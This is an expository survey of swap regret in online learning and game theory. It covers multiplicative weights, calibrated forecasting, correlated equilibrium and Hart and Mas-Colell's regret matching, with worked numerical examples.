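# Swap regret minimisation: why it matters, the optimal rates and the efficient algorithms

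## Regret in repeated decisions: external, internal and swap

Swap regret measures how much better a decision maker who repeatedly faces the same options would have done by replacing each option, wherever it was chosen, with its best substitute in hindsight. For example, every A might become B and every C might become D. The concept is used in game theory and in online learning, the part of machine learning that studies step-by-step decisions in an environment that may change without warning. It grew out of work on probability forecasts by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the 1990s.

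When every player in a repeated game has low swap regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium, a standard notion of rational play that Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. Low swap regret also yields forecasts whose stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. It protects a learner from exploitation too, because an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can gain almost no more than they could by committing publicly to a strategy in advance.

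### The repeated decision problem

There are N actions and T rounds. In round t the learner chooses a probability distribution p_t over the actions, where p_t(i) is the probability of action i. An adversary then assigns each action i a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss for the round is the weighted average Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i). Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, use the example of driving to work, where the actions are routes and the loss is the travel time that day. The adversary in this example is traffic, and the term means only that a guarantee must hold whatever the losses are.

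Regret compares the learner's loss with that of simpler alternatives to what the learner did, and each kind of regret uses a different family of alternatives. The best sequence of actions, free to change every round, is too demanding a benchmark. Each round, the adversary could give loss 0 to the action the learner is least likely to play and loss 1 to all the others. The learner plays that action with probability at most 1/N, so its loss over T rounds is at least T(1 − 1/N), while the best sequence has loss 0. With four actions and 100 rounds, the gap is at least 75, whatever the learner does.

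External regret compares the learner with the best single action:

R_ext = Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i) − min_j Σ_t ℓ_t(j)

Internal regret is the most the learner could have saved by moving the weight on one action i to one other action j in every round:

R_int = max_{i,j} Σ_t p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(j)]

An investor might have such a regret about having bought IBM shares each time instead of Microsoft. Swap regret allows all such replacements at once. F ranges over all functions from actions to actions:

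R_swap = max_F Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(F(i))]

All of these are totals over T rounds, and dividing by T gives the average regret, which this report writes as ε. Blum and Mansour coined "swap regret" in *From External to Internal Regret*, whose title uses the older term "internal regret", and some later writers use the two terms interchangeably.

There are N^N functions F, which is 256 for four actions and ten billion for ten. Nobody has to search through them, because the best substitute for action i does not depend on the substitute for any other action. The maximum therefore splits into one small problem per action:

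R_swap = Σ_i max_j Σ_t p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(j)]

Swap regret compares the player's actions against every function F. External regret uses only the functions that send every action to the same j, so R_ext ≤ R_swap. Internal regret uses only those that change one action and leave the rest alone, so R_int ≤ R_swap. In the other direction, the split formula writes R_swap as a sum of N terms, each at most R_int, so R_swap ≤ N · R_int.

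That factor N matters when N is large. A learner who puts weight 1/N on every action in every round has internal regret of at most T/N, however bad those actions are, because no single replacement changes more than 1/N of the play. With a thousand actions, the average internal regret per round is at most 0.001. Swap regret adds up the savings from replacing each action, which is why most of the modern theory uses it.

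### A four-action example

Take 100 rounds and four actions. The learner plays A in every odd round and C in every even round.

| Action | Loss in odd rounds | Loss in even rounds | Total if played throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 75 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 50 |

The learner loses 0.5 in each round, 50 in all. The best single actions, B and D, also lose 50, so external regret is 0.

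Replacing A with B lowers the learner's loss by 0.5 in each of the 50 odd rounds, or 25 in total, while replacing A with C or D raises it by 25. Replacing C with D also lowers the loss by 25, while replacing C with A or B raises it by 25. The best single replacement therefore lowers the loss by 25, so internal regret is 25. The function F that sends A to B and C to D achieves both reductions, so swap regret is 50, the learner's entire loss.

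An external regret of 0 means that no fixed action would have done better, so the learner's play is perfect by that measure. The internal regret of 25 is the most it could have gained by replacing one action with another, here A with B. The swap regret of 50 is what it could have gained by making all such replacements together. The learner could evidently tell odd rounds from even ones, since it consistently played a different action in each, but both actions were mediocre choices for their rounds. Hartline (2026) makes the general point in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a learner who acts differently in different rounds reveals some information about them, and that low swap regret means the learner has made full use of that information.

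Without D, external regret in the table is still 0 and replacing A with B still saves 25, so three actions are enough to separate external from internal regret. Two actions are not enough, because replacing one with the other wherever it occurs means playing the other throughout. Every internal deviation is then also an external one, so swap regret is zero whenever external regret is zero. Swap regret can exceed external regret when both replacements save something, but it is never more than twice as large.

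### Multiplicative weights and the minimax rate

Small external regret is easier to achieve than small swap regret, and most swap-regret algorithms are built from external-regret algorithms. A learner must randomise to guarantee small external regret, because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next action and put loss 1 on it and 0 on the others. The learner then loses T over T rounds, while some action loses at most T/N. This rules out follow the leader, the natural first idea, which plays whichever action has the smallest total loss so far.

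Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge, is the standard remedy. Every action starts with weight 1. In each round the learner plays actions with probabilities proportional to their weights, then multiplies the weight of each action i by 1 − ηℓ_t(i), where η is a small step size. The learner gradually plays bad actions less often, while still sometimes playing actions that are close to the best so far.

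The proof, as Blum and Mansour present it, follows the total weight W. It starts at N. Because the probabilities are proportional to the weights, each update removes a fraction of W equal to η times the learner's loss in that round. Write L for the learner's total loss. Since ln(1 − z) ≤ −z, the final weight satisfies ln W ≤ ln N − ηL. But W is also at least the weight of any single action k, whose total loss is L_k, and for z up to 1/2 we have ln(1 − z) ≥ −z − z², so ln W ≥ −ηL_k − η²T. Putting the two together,

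L ≤ L_k + ηT + (ln N)/η

Choosing η = √(ln N / T) balances the last two terms and gives R_ext ≤ 2√(T ln N), provided T is at least 4 ln N. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 526, or 0.053 per round. Reaching average regret ε takes about 4 ln N / ε² rounds. For ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2,800 rounds with a thousand actions and 5,500 with a million, because squaring the number of actions doubles the number of rounds.

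The minimax rate is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee against the worst adversary, as a function of N and T. An algorithm's guarantee gives an upper bound on this rate, and an adversary that forces large regret on every algorithm gives a lower bound. For external regret, an adversary that flips coins gives a lower bound. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round a fair coin decides which has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Every learner has expected loss T/2, but the luckier action's loss is on average below T/2 by an amount of order √T, about 4 when T is 100 and about 40 when T is 10,000. With N actions and independent coins, this gap grows to about √((T/2) ln N) when both N and T are large.

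The best-tuned algorithms achieve that figure, and *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) gives a lower bound that matches it down to the leading constant and holds for finite N and T. So the minimax rate for external regret is √(T log N), and multiplicative weights attains it. With only a few actions, a small improvement is still possible, as *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) shows that the exactly optimal algorithm lies outside the multiplicative-weights family.

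Matching upper and lower bounds for swap regret took much longer to find, and they depend on details of the set-up that barely matter here.

### Adversary, feedback and scoring

An oblivious adversary fixes all T loss vectors before the first round, possibly at random. An adaptive adversary may choose ℓ_t after seeing how the learner played in earlier rounds. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) also defines a strong adaptive adversary, who sees the current distribution p_t as well. Multiplicative weights keeps its guarantee even against this adversary. A guarantee is stronger if it holds against a stronger adversary, while a lower bound is stronger if it needs only a weaker one. In a game the other players react to what they see, so guarantees against oblivious adversaries are not enough. Hartline gives the example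 of an algorithm that adds one random bonus to each action's record at the start, then always plays the action with the best record so far. The analysis works for losses fixed in advance, but to cover adaptive adversaries the learner has to redraw the bonuses every round.

Under full information, the learner sees the whole loss vector ℓ_t after each round. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it played, as a driver learns the travel time only of the route taken. The learner can still estimate the whole vector with a standard method: after playing i, it records ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) as the loss of i and 0 as the loss of every other action. Since it plays i with probability p_t(i), the recorded loss is correct on average. These estimates are noisy, because an action with probability 0.01 produces entries up to 100, so many bandit algorithms force some exploration of every action.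 Hartline quotes a regret bound of 2.63√(TN ln N) for the best-known algorithm of this type. For a fixed ε, full information requires on the order of log N rounds, and bandit feedback on the order of N.

Distributional regret uses the probabilities p_t, as the formulas above do, while realised-action regret uses the single action that the learner draws from p_t. The choice hardly matters for external regret, because luck in the draws shifts the total by an amount of order √T, but it can matter greatly for swap regret. Suppose 100 actions have independent coin-flip losses for a million rounds, and the learner plays uniformly at random throughout. Under distributional regret, every action has the same weight in every round, so the best swap sends all of them to the luckiest action and reduces the total loss by about 1,250. Under realised-action regret, the swap for action 1 applies only to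 the roughly 10,000 rounds in which the learner played it, and on those rounds some other action was ahead by about 125 through luck. The same holds for each of the 100 actions, usually with a different substitute, so the reductions add up to about 12,500, which is √N = 10 times larger. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) stress in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* that the older lower bound for swap regret relies on realised actions, and that a learner scored on its distribution can escape it.

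### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a game, each player's losses depend on what the others do. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares or yields. The first number in each cell is Row's loss.

| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Row yields** | 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose a device draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each driver only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower their expected loss by applying any function F to their recommended actions while the others obey. It is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no F lowers a player's expected loss by more than ε.

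Suppose the device chooses (dare, yield), (yield, dare) and (yield, yield) with probability 1/3 each. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and loses 0 by obeying against 0.2 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to dare or yield, so the expected loss is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 from obeying and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 from daring. Disobeying either recommendation increases a driver's expected loss, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver's expected loss is 0.267. Without a device, each driver dares with probability 1/3 in the symmetric equilibrium and has an expected loss of 0.333.

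A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to meet a weaker condition, that no player gains by ignoring the device and committing in advance to one fixed action. Chicken cannot show the difference because each player has only two actions. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) notes that the sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in that case, for the same reason that two actions could not separate the regrets.

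Suppose each driver has a third action, stalling, which affects the opponent exactly as yielding does but costs the driver who does it 0.05 more. The device recommends as before, with "stall" in place of every "yield". Obeying now costs (0 + 0.65 + 0.25)/3 = 0.3 on average, while committing to daring or yielding costs 0.333 and committing to stalling costs 0.383. Neither driver gains by committing to one action instead of obeying, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who hears "stall" can save 0.05 by yielding instead.

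Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, shows that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets a short list of requirements. One of these rules out this defect by forbidding the recommendation of any action that another action beats whatever the opponents do. Blum and Mansour proved the matching result for regret, that a learner with swap regret R puts average weight of at most R/(δT) on actions that some other action beats by at least δ in every circumstance. Low external regret alone does not ensure this.

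External and swap regret can differ even when no action is dominated. Hartline describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie is far worse than a loss, and a device picks (scissors, paper) or (paper, scissors) with equal probability. A player told to play paper knows that the opponent has scissors and would rather play rock. Committing to rock in advance gains nothing, because it wins half the time and loses half the time, and committing to paper or scissors risks a tie. As in the four-action example, the player's own move carries information that no fixed action can use.

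Some papers define ε-correlated equilibrium by single replacements, as internal regret does. The two definitions agree at ε = 0 but differ when ε > 0. Babichenko and colleagues point out that the single-replacement version is weak. In any game with at least k actions per player, suppose the device numbers the actions and gives all players the same number, drawn uniformly from 1 to k. A single replacement affects at most 1/k of the draws, so this counts as a 1/k-correlated equilibrium under the single-replacement definition, whatever the losses are. When N is large, the approximation is therefore meaningful only if the definition counts swaps together.

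## Calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium, 1974–1999

Correlated equilibrium was first defined without an account of how players might reach one. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Aumann (1974) let players condition their actions on events outside the game. According to Forges and Ray's (2024) retrospective of the same title, he added a set of states of the world to the game, and each player holds subjective probabilities over these states. Drivers at a crossing, for example, condition their actions on a traffic light, so that one stops exactly when the other goes.

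Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, then argued that rational players need no device. He assumed that all players minimise their expected loss given what they know, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also assumed that the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Under these assumptions, their joint play is a correlated equilibrium.

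The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the short proof. In every state of the world, a player's action i has the lowest expected loss given that player's information. Players know their own actions, so they could have played F(i) instead, but that would not have lowered their expected loss. When losses are averaged over all states with the common prior, no function F lowers any player's expected loss, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Without a common prior, players average with different probabilities, and the equilibrium condition holds for each player only under that player's own beliefs.

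The players in this argument don't have to randomise, because the probabilities describe what the other players don't know about a player's action. But the argument assumes a shared prior and doesn't explain how players who start with different beliefs could reach an equilibrium. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, answered this question by replacing the shared prior with calibration, a property of forecasts that anyone can check against past play.

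### Calibrated forecasts

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a weather forecaster well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration does not require much skill. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, as is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day. Foster and Vohra, in *Calibration* (2011), add a third forecaster, who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one. These forecasts are not calibrated, although they are far more useful than a constant 50%.

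Dawid proved that Bayesian forecasters must expect to be calibrated. Under a forecaster's own probabilities, the difference between each day's outcome and the forecast has mean zero, whatever happened before. The forecaster therefore assigns probability one to these differences averaging out to zero over any infinite set of days selected without knowing the outcomes. Dawid found this troubling. Forecasters who see rain on half of their 30% days, year after year, must attribute this to luck, because their own probabilities rule out systematic error. If they correct future forecasts to fit the record, they depart from the probabilities they started with.

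Dawid thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that some forecasting method would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in one page that no deterministic method is. An adversary who knows the method can predict its forecasts and make it rain on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes's own proof uses a random adversary, who makes the chance of rain differ from whatever the forecaster announces.

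The adversary in this argument sees the forecast before choosing the weather. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which had circulated since 1991, that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on every sequence. The adversary may know the method and the whole history, but not the forecaster's next random draw.

Very little randomness is enough. Several proofs had already appeared when Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, offered another, asking whether the literature needed one more and answering "Probably not." The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into m bins of equal width and always announces the midpoint of a bin. On each day:

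- If the rain frequency on some bin's past days lies inside that bin, or the forecaster has never used the bin, announce its midpoint.
- Otherwise every bin has had too much rain or too little. The lowest bin cannot have had too little and the highest cannot have had too much, so somewhere a bin with too much rain lies directly below a bin with too little. Announce one of these two midpoints at random.

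Rain makes the lower bin's error worse and the upper bin's error better, and a dry day does the opposite. The forecaster chooses the odds of using each bin so that, weighted by the current errors, the expected harm equals the expected benefit whatever the weather. A theorem by David Blackwell on repeated games then implies that all the errors shrink towards zero. With a hundred bins, the forecaster hides only which of two neighbouring forecasts, such as 48.5% and 49.5%, will be used.

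### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

In Foster and Vohra's 1997 model, each player forecasts the opponent's next action in every round and plays a best response to the forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

The game of Chicken shows why. If Column dares with probability q, Row expects to lose q by daring and 0.2 + 0.4q by yielding, so Row dares whenever the forecast q is at most 1/3. Suppose Row forecast 10% in 200 rounds and 30% in 100 rounds, and dared in all 300. If the forecasts are calibrated, Column dared in about 20 + 30 = 50 of those rounds, or 17%. That is below 1/3, so daring was the best response to Column's average play in the rounds when Row dared. This is the correlated-equilibrium condition for the recommendation "dare".

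The general proof has the same steps:

1. Fix an action i. The player plays i only when the forecast lies in the set M(i) of opponent behaviour to which i is a best response.
2. M(i) is convex, meaning that any average of points in the set is also in the set. This is because expected loss is linear in the forecast: if i is at least as good as j against two forecasts, it is at least as good against any mixture of them.
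3. By calibration, the opponent's actual play in the rounds with a given forecast matches that forecast in the long run.
4. The opponent's play over all the rounds with action i is therefore close to an average of forecasts in M(i), and so close to M(i) itself. In the limit, i is a best response to it.

If the player uses i in a vanishing share of rounds, step 4 can fail for i, but then i has no weight in the limit. With more than two players, each player must forecast the joint behaviour of all the others.

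The proof needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. In matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast 50% heads in every round, so both are always indifferent, and both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins match every time, and Column would do better by reversing every move.

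Foster and Vohra also proved a converse, that in almost every game, players with suitable calibrated forecasts can reach any correlated equilibrium. The players can follow a fixed sequence of joint actions whose frequencies match the equilibrium, each forecasting the opponent's behaviour conditional on their own next move in the sequence. The exceptions are games where two actions are best responses to exactly the same forecasts and a fixed tie-breaking rule always picks one of them. Calibration alone therefore does not guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which they choose independently.

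Ordinary learning rules may reach neither. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player forecasts that the opponent will play every action as often as in the past, and best-responds. This is follow the leader applied to a game. Lloyd Shapley found the following game, here with Row's loss first, in which fictitious play never settles:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
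| **2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Fictitious play cycles through the six cells in which one player loses 0, staying longer in each cell every time round. Its forecasts are the overall frequencies of past play, which lag behind the cycle, so they are not calibrated. Only one correlated equilibrium uses just those six cells, and it gives each probability 1/6. Under it, each player loses 1/2 on average, compared with 2/3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play never comes close to this correlated equilibrium, but Foster and Vohra's results imply that some calibrated forecasts lead to it.

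Foster and Vohra also used Dawid's work to reach Aumann's 1987 conclusion by a different argument. Bayesian players expect their own forecasts to be calibrated. If they share a prior, they expect everyone else's forecasts to be calibrated too, so they expect to end up in a correlated equilibrium.

### Small regret produces calibrated forecasts

A forecaster who may announce only the probabilities 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 chooses among m + 1 actions in each round. Let y_t be 1 if it rains in round t and 0 otherwise, and let the loss for announcing i/m be the squared error (y_t − i/m)². Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster with small internal regret under this loss is calibrated, up to the grid spacing 1/m. Mansour, Kirshenbaum and Sela (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, give a short version of the proof.

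Let n_i be the number of rounds in which the forecaster announces i/m, and ρ_i the fraction of those rounds with rain. (If the forecaster randomises, n_i is the total probability on i/m, and ρ_i weights each round by that probability.) Over these rounds, the average squared error of any fixed forecast a is

ρ_i(1 − ρ_i) + (ρ_i − a)²

The first term does not depend on a, so it cancels when two forecasts are compared. The amount saved by replacing i/m with j/m throughout is

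n_i [(ρ_i − i/m)² − (ρ_i − j/m)²]

Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. The squared error is 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry day, 29 in total. Saying 50% would have given an error of 0.25 every day, 25 in total. The forecaster's regret is therefore 4, which is 100 × (0.5 − 0.3)². A forecaster with internal regret below 4 cannot have made this mistake.

Had it rained on 34 of the 100 days, the forecaster would have been off by 4 points but would have had no regret on a grid of tenths, since 30% is closer to 34% than 40% is. The regret reveals only errors that a better grid point would have corrected. Some grid point always lies within 1/(2m) of ρ_i, so

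n_i (ρ_i − i/m)² ≤ (saving from the best replacement for i/m) + n_i/(4m²)

Adding up over all grid points, the savings sum to the swap regret:

Σ_i n_i (ρ_i − i/m)² ≤ R_swap + T/(4m²)

The left side is the squared calibration error. Swap regret is at most m + 1 times internal regret, so on a fixed grid small internal regret per round implies small swap regret per round. R_swap is also at most the squared calibration error, because no replacement for i/m can save more than n_i(ρ_i − i/m)². On a fine grid, swap regret and squared calibration error are nearly the same.

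The choice of loss matters because minimising regret under absolute error would lead a forecaster to exaggerate. A forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 30% loses 0.42 on average by saying so, but only 0.3 by saying 0%.

### The width of the grid

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the same T rounds over more forecasts, so each forecast has a shorter and noisier record. The usual measure of miscalibration is the total calibration error Σ_i n_i |ρ_i − i/m|.

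Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey analyses the trade-off with the minimax theorem, which holds that in a finite two-player game of pure conflict it does not matter who commits to a random strategy first. Suppose the adversary had to reveal its strategy in advance. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest grid point. Rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the total error. Luck adds about √n_i/2 at a grid point with n_i rounds, and at most √((m + 1)T)/2 in total. By the minimax theorem, some randomised forecaster does equally well without knowing the adversary's strategy. For a million rounds, the bounds are:

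| Grid | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths | 50,000 | 1,658 | 51,658 |
| Hundredths | 5,000 | 5,025 | 10,025 |
| Thousandths | 500 | 15,819 | 16,319 |

The two errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), which is 100 here, and the total error is then of order T^(2/3). This was the best known guarantee until the 2020s.

Chance adds to regret, because a forecaster whose 30% days turned out 31% wet would have done better to say 31%. Under squared loss, this adds a roughly constant amount of regret per grid point, so the swap regret is of order m, up to logarithmic factors. The squared calibration error is then of order m + T/m², which is T^(1/3) at m = T^(1/3). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total error is at most of order √(T × T^(1/3)) = T^(2/3). A general-purpose swap-regret algorithm that doesn't use the shape of the squared loss guarantees only about √(mT), and the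 same calculation then gives T^(4/5).

### From swap regret to correlated equilibrium

Players can also minimise regret over their own actions without making forecasts. If each player's swap regret over T rounds is at most R, the empirical distribution of their joint play is an (R/T)-correlated equilibrium.

To prove this, let Q be the distribution that results from picking one of the T rounds uniformly at random and drawing every player's action as in that round. Fix a player and a function F. Let p_t be the player's distribution in round t, and let ℓ_t(i) be the expected loss of action i against what the others did in that round. The player's expected loss under Q is

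(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i)

If the player applies F to every recommendation while the others obey, it becomes

(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(F(i))

The difference is 1/T times the regret for not having used F, so it is at most R/T. This holds for every player and every F, which is the definition of an (R/T)-correlated equilibrium.

If every driver in a game of Chicken has swap regret of at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, consider a device that recommends actions by replaying a random past round. No driver could gain more than 0.01 per round by any rule for disobeying it. The theorem holds however the players learn, even if they don't know each other's losses. If Q is computed from the actions the players drew instead of their probabilities, the same proof works with realised-action regret.

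With external regret, the proof works only for functions F that send every action to the same j, so Q is only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In the version of Chicken with stalling, suppose the drivers cycle through the device's three recommended pairs for 300 rounds. Each driver's external regret is negative, but each stalls 200 times and would have saved 0.05 each time by yielding. Each driver's swap regret is therefore 10, and it grows in proportion to T if the cycle continues.

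External regret is enough in two-player games where the losses always add up to the same constant. Blum and Mansour show that a player with external regret R over T rounds loses on average at most v + R/T, where v is the smallest loss a mixed strategy can guarantee. This is because some fixed action loses at most v on average against the opponent's play, and the player's average loss is at most R/T more than that action's.

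If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria but need not converge to any one of them. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken play (dare, yield) for 10 rounds, (yield, dare) for 100, (dare, yield) for 1,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. Each driver always best-responds to the other, so swap regret is zero throughout. The empirical distribution is always a mixture of these two equilibria, and so is itself a correlated equilibrium, but it never converges, because at the end of each block that block's pair accounts for more than 90% of all rounds so far.

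## Procedures with small internal regret, 2000–2005

Players who all keep their internal regret small approach a correlated equilibrium, but multiplicative weights does not keep it small. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give an example with three actions whose losses change twice. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the losses per round are:

| Action | First T/3 rounds | Next T/3 rounds | Last T/3 rounds |
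|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have equal total losses after two thirds of the rounds, and the algorithm soon moves almost all its weight to B. C has the smallest loss in each of the remaining rounds, but its earlier losses were so large that its weight never recovers. When T is large, the learner plays B in nearly all of the last T/3 rounds. Playing C instead would have lowered its loss by 1/6 each time, so its internal regret is about T/18. Its external regret is small because B is the best single action in hindsight and the learner's total loss is close to B's.

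In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra gave the first procedures that keep internal regret small, but a player using their calibrated forecasts must predict the joint behaviour of all opponents on an ever finer grid. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced a procedure that needs no forecasts.

### Regret matching

Suppose a player chose action i in round t. For every other action j, the player computes how much lower the average loss would have been with j in place of i in every past round:

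D_t(i,j) = (1/t) Σ [ℓ_s(i) − ℓ_s(j)], summed over the rounds s ≤ t in which the player chose i

The regret R_t(i,j) equals D_t(i,j) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. In round t + 1 the player switches from i to j with probability R_t(i,j)/μ, and otherwise repeats i. The constant μ must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating i. Hart and Mas-Colell call this procedure regret matching. The player needs to know the past play and their own losses, but not the other players' losses, and has to update N(N − 1) averages.

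In the game of Chicken from the first section, changing one's action never changes one's loss by more than 0.4, so μ = 0.5 is large enough. One possible run starts with both drivers daring:

| Round | Row | Column | Losses | Row's chance of switching next | Column's chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dare | dare | 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | yield | yield | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
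| 3 | dare | yield | 0, 0.6 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | dare | yield | 0, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

After round 1, each driver would have saved 0.4 by yielding, so each switches with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and here both do. After round 2, each would have saved 0.2 by daring in that round, or 0.1 averaged over the two rounds, so each switches with probability 0.2, and only Row does. Row has now dared in rounds 1 and 3. Yielding instead would have saved 0.4 in round 1 and lost 0.2 in round 3, a net saving of 0.2, or 0.067 per round. Row happens to dare again, and the net saving falls to 0. Column has no regret for yielding either, so neither driver switches again. Column still regrets daring in round 1, but that regret averages 0.4/t after t rounds, which shrinks towards 0.

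Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The run above settles on a pure Nash equilibrium. If play does not settle in this way, the empirical distribution must leave the set infinitely often, though by distances that shrink to zero. This is because all regrets are zero inside the set, and a player with no regrets does not change action.

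In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell adapt the procedure to players who don't know the game and see only their own actions and payoffs. Such a player uses the payoffs from rounds in which they played action j to estimate what j would have earned in the other rounds.

### Blackwell's theorem and balanced flows

Regret matching came from a more exact procedure, which Hart and Mas-Colell derived from the theorem of Blackwell's that Foster used in his 1999 proof of calibration. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), Blackwell considered repeated games in which each round produces several numbers, for example a commuter's travel time and cost. The player chooses a target set, such as "at most 30 minutes and at most 5 euros", and tries to bring the average outcome into it, whatever the opponent does.

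Suppose the target is convex and the average so far lies outside it. Let F be the point of the target nearest to the average, and draw a boundary through F perpendicular to the line from F to the average. The whole target lies on one side of this boundary and the average on the other. Blackwell's condition is that the player has some distribution over actions for which the expected next outcome is on the target's side, whatever the opponent does. If this holds wherever the average lies, the player can always pull the average back towards the target. Chance and movement parallel to the boundary can still carry the average away, but one round changes an average over t rounds by only about 1/t, and the distance to the target shrinks as 1/√t. For convex targets the condition is also necessary.

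To apply the theorem to internal regret, take one number for each ordered pair of actions (i,j), namely the saving p(i)[ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)] from replacing i with j in that round. The target is the set where none of these numbers is positive. The nearest point of the target replaces every positive average by 0, so the direction from the target to the current average is the matrix R of regrets. Blackwell's condition then asks for a distribution p such that, for every loss vector ℓ,

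Σ_{i,j} R(i,j) p(i) [ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)] ≤ 0

Collecting the terms that contain each ℓ(i) turns the left side into

Σ_i ℓ(i) [ p(i) Σ_j R(i,j) − Σ_k p(k) R(k,i) ]

Think of p(i)R(i,j) as an amount of probability flowing from i to j. The bracket for action i is then the flow out of i minus the flow into i. Every flow leaves one action and enters another, so the brackets add up to zero. If any bracket were not zero, at least one would be positive, and an adversary could put loss 1 on that action and 0 on the others. The player can therefore meet the condition only by choosing p so that the flows balance at every action:

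p(i) Σ_j R(i,j) = Σ_k p(k) R(k,i)

Let Q be the matrix of switching probabilities in regret matching, with R(i,j)/μ in row i and column j and the probability of staying put on the diagonal. The balance equation is then p = pQ, so p is a stationary distribution of Q. As Hartline notes, every finite matrix of this kind has at least one. The player finds one by solving N linear equations.

Suppose a learner's only regrets are 0.03 for playing A instead of B, 0.02 for playing B instead of C, and 0.01 for playing C instead of A. The flows balance when 0.03 p(A) = 0.02 p(B) = 0.01 p(C), so the probabilities are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. For any losses in the next round, the sum of the expected reductions in loss from the three replacements, weighted by the current regrets, is proportional to [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] + [ℓ(B) − ℓ(C)] + [ℓ(C) − ℓ(A)], which is zero.

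Because of this cancellation, the sum of the squares of all positive total regrets grows in each round by at most the sum of the squares of that round's savings, which is at most N − 1. After T rounds the sum of squared regrets is at most (N − 1)T, so no single regret exceeds √((N − 1)T).

Applying the same theorem to the N single actions instead of the N(N − 1) pairs gives an external-regret algorithm. The player chooses only actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

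### What regret matching gives up

A player who uses the stationary distribution of Q has vanishing internal regret against any opponents. With regret matching, the player instead takes one random step with Q from the last action, and so never has to solve for the stationary distribution. Hart and Mas-Colell valued this simplicity, and suggested testing any procedure by trying to explain it in words. But their guarantee for regret matching assumes that all players use it.

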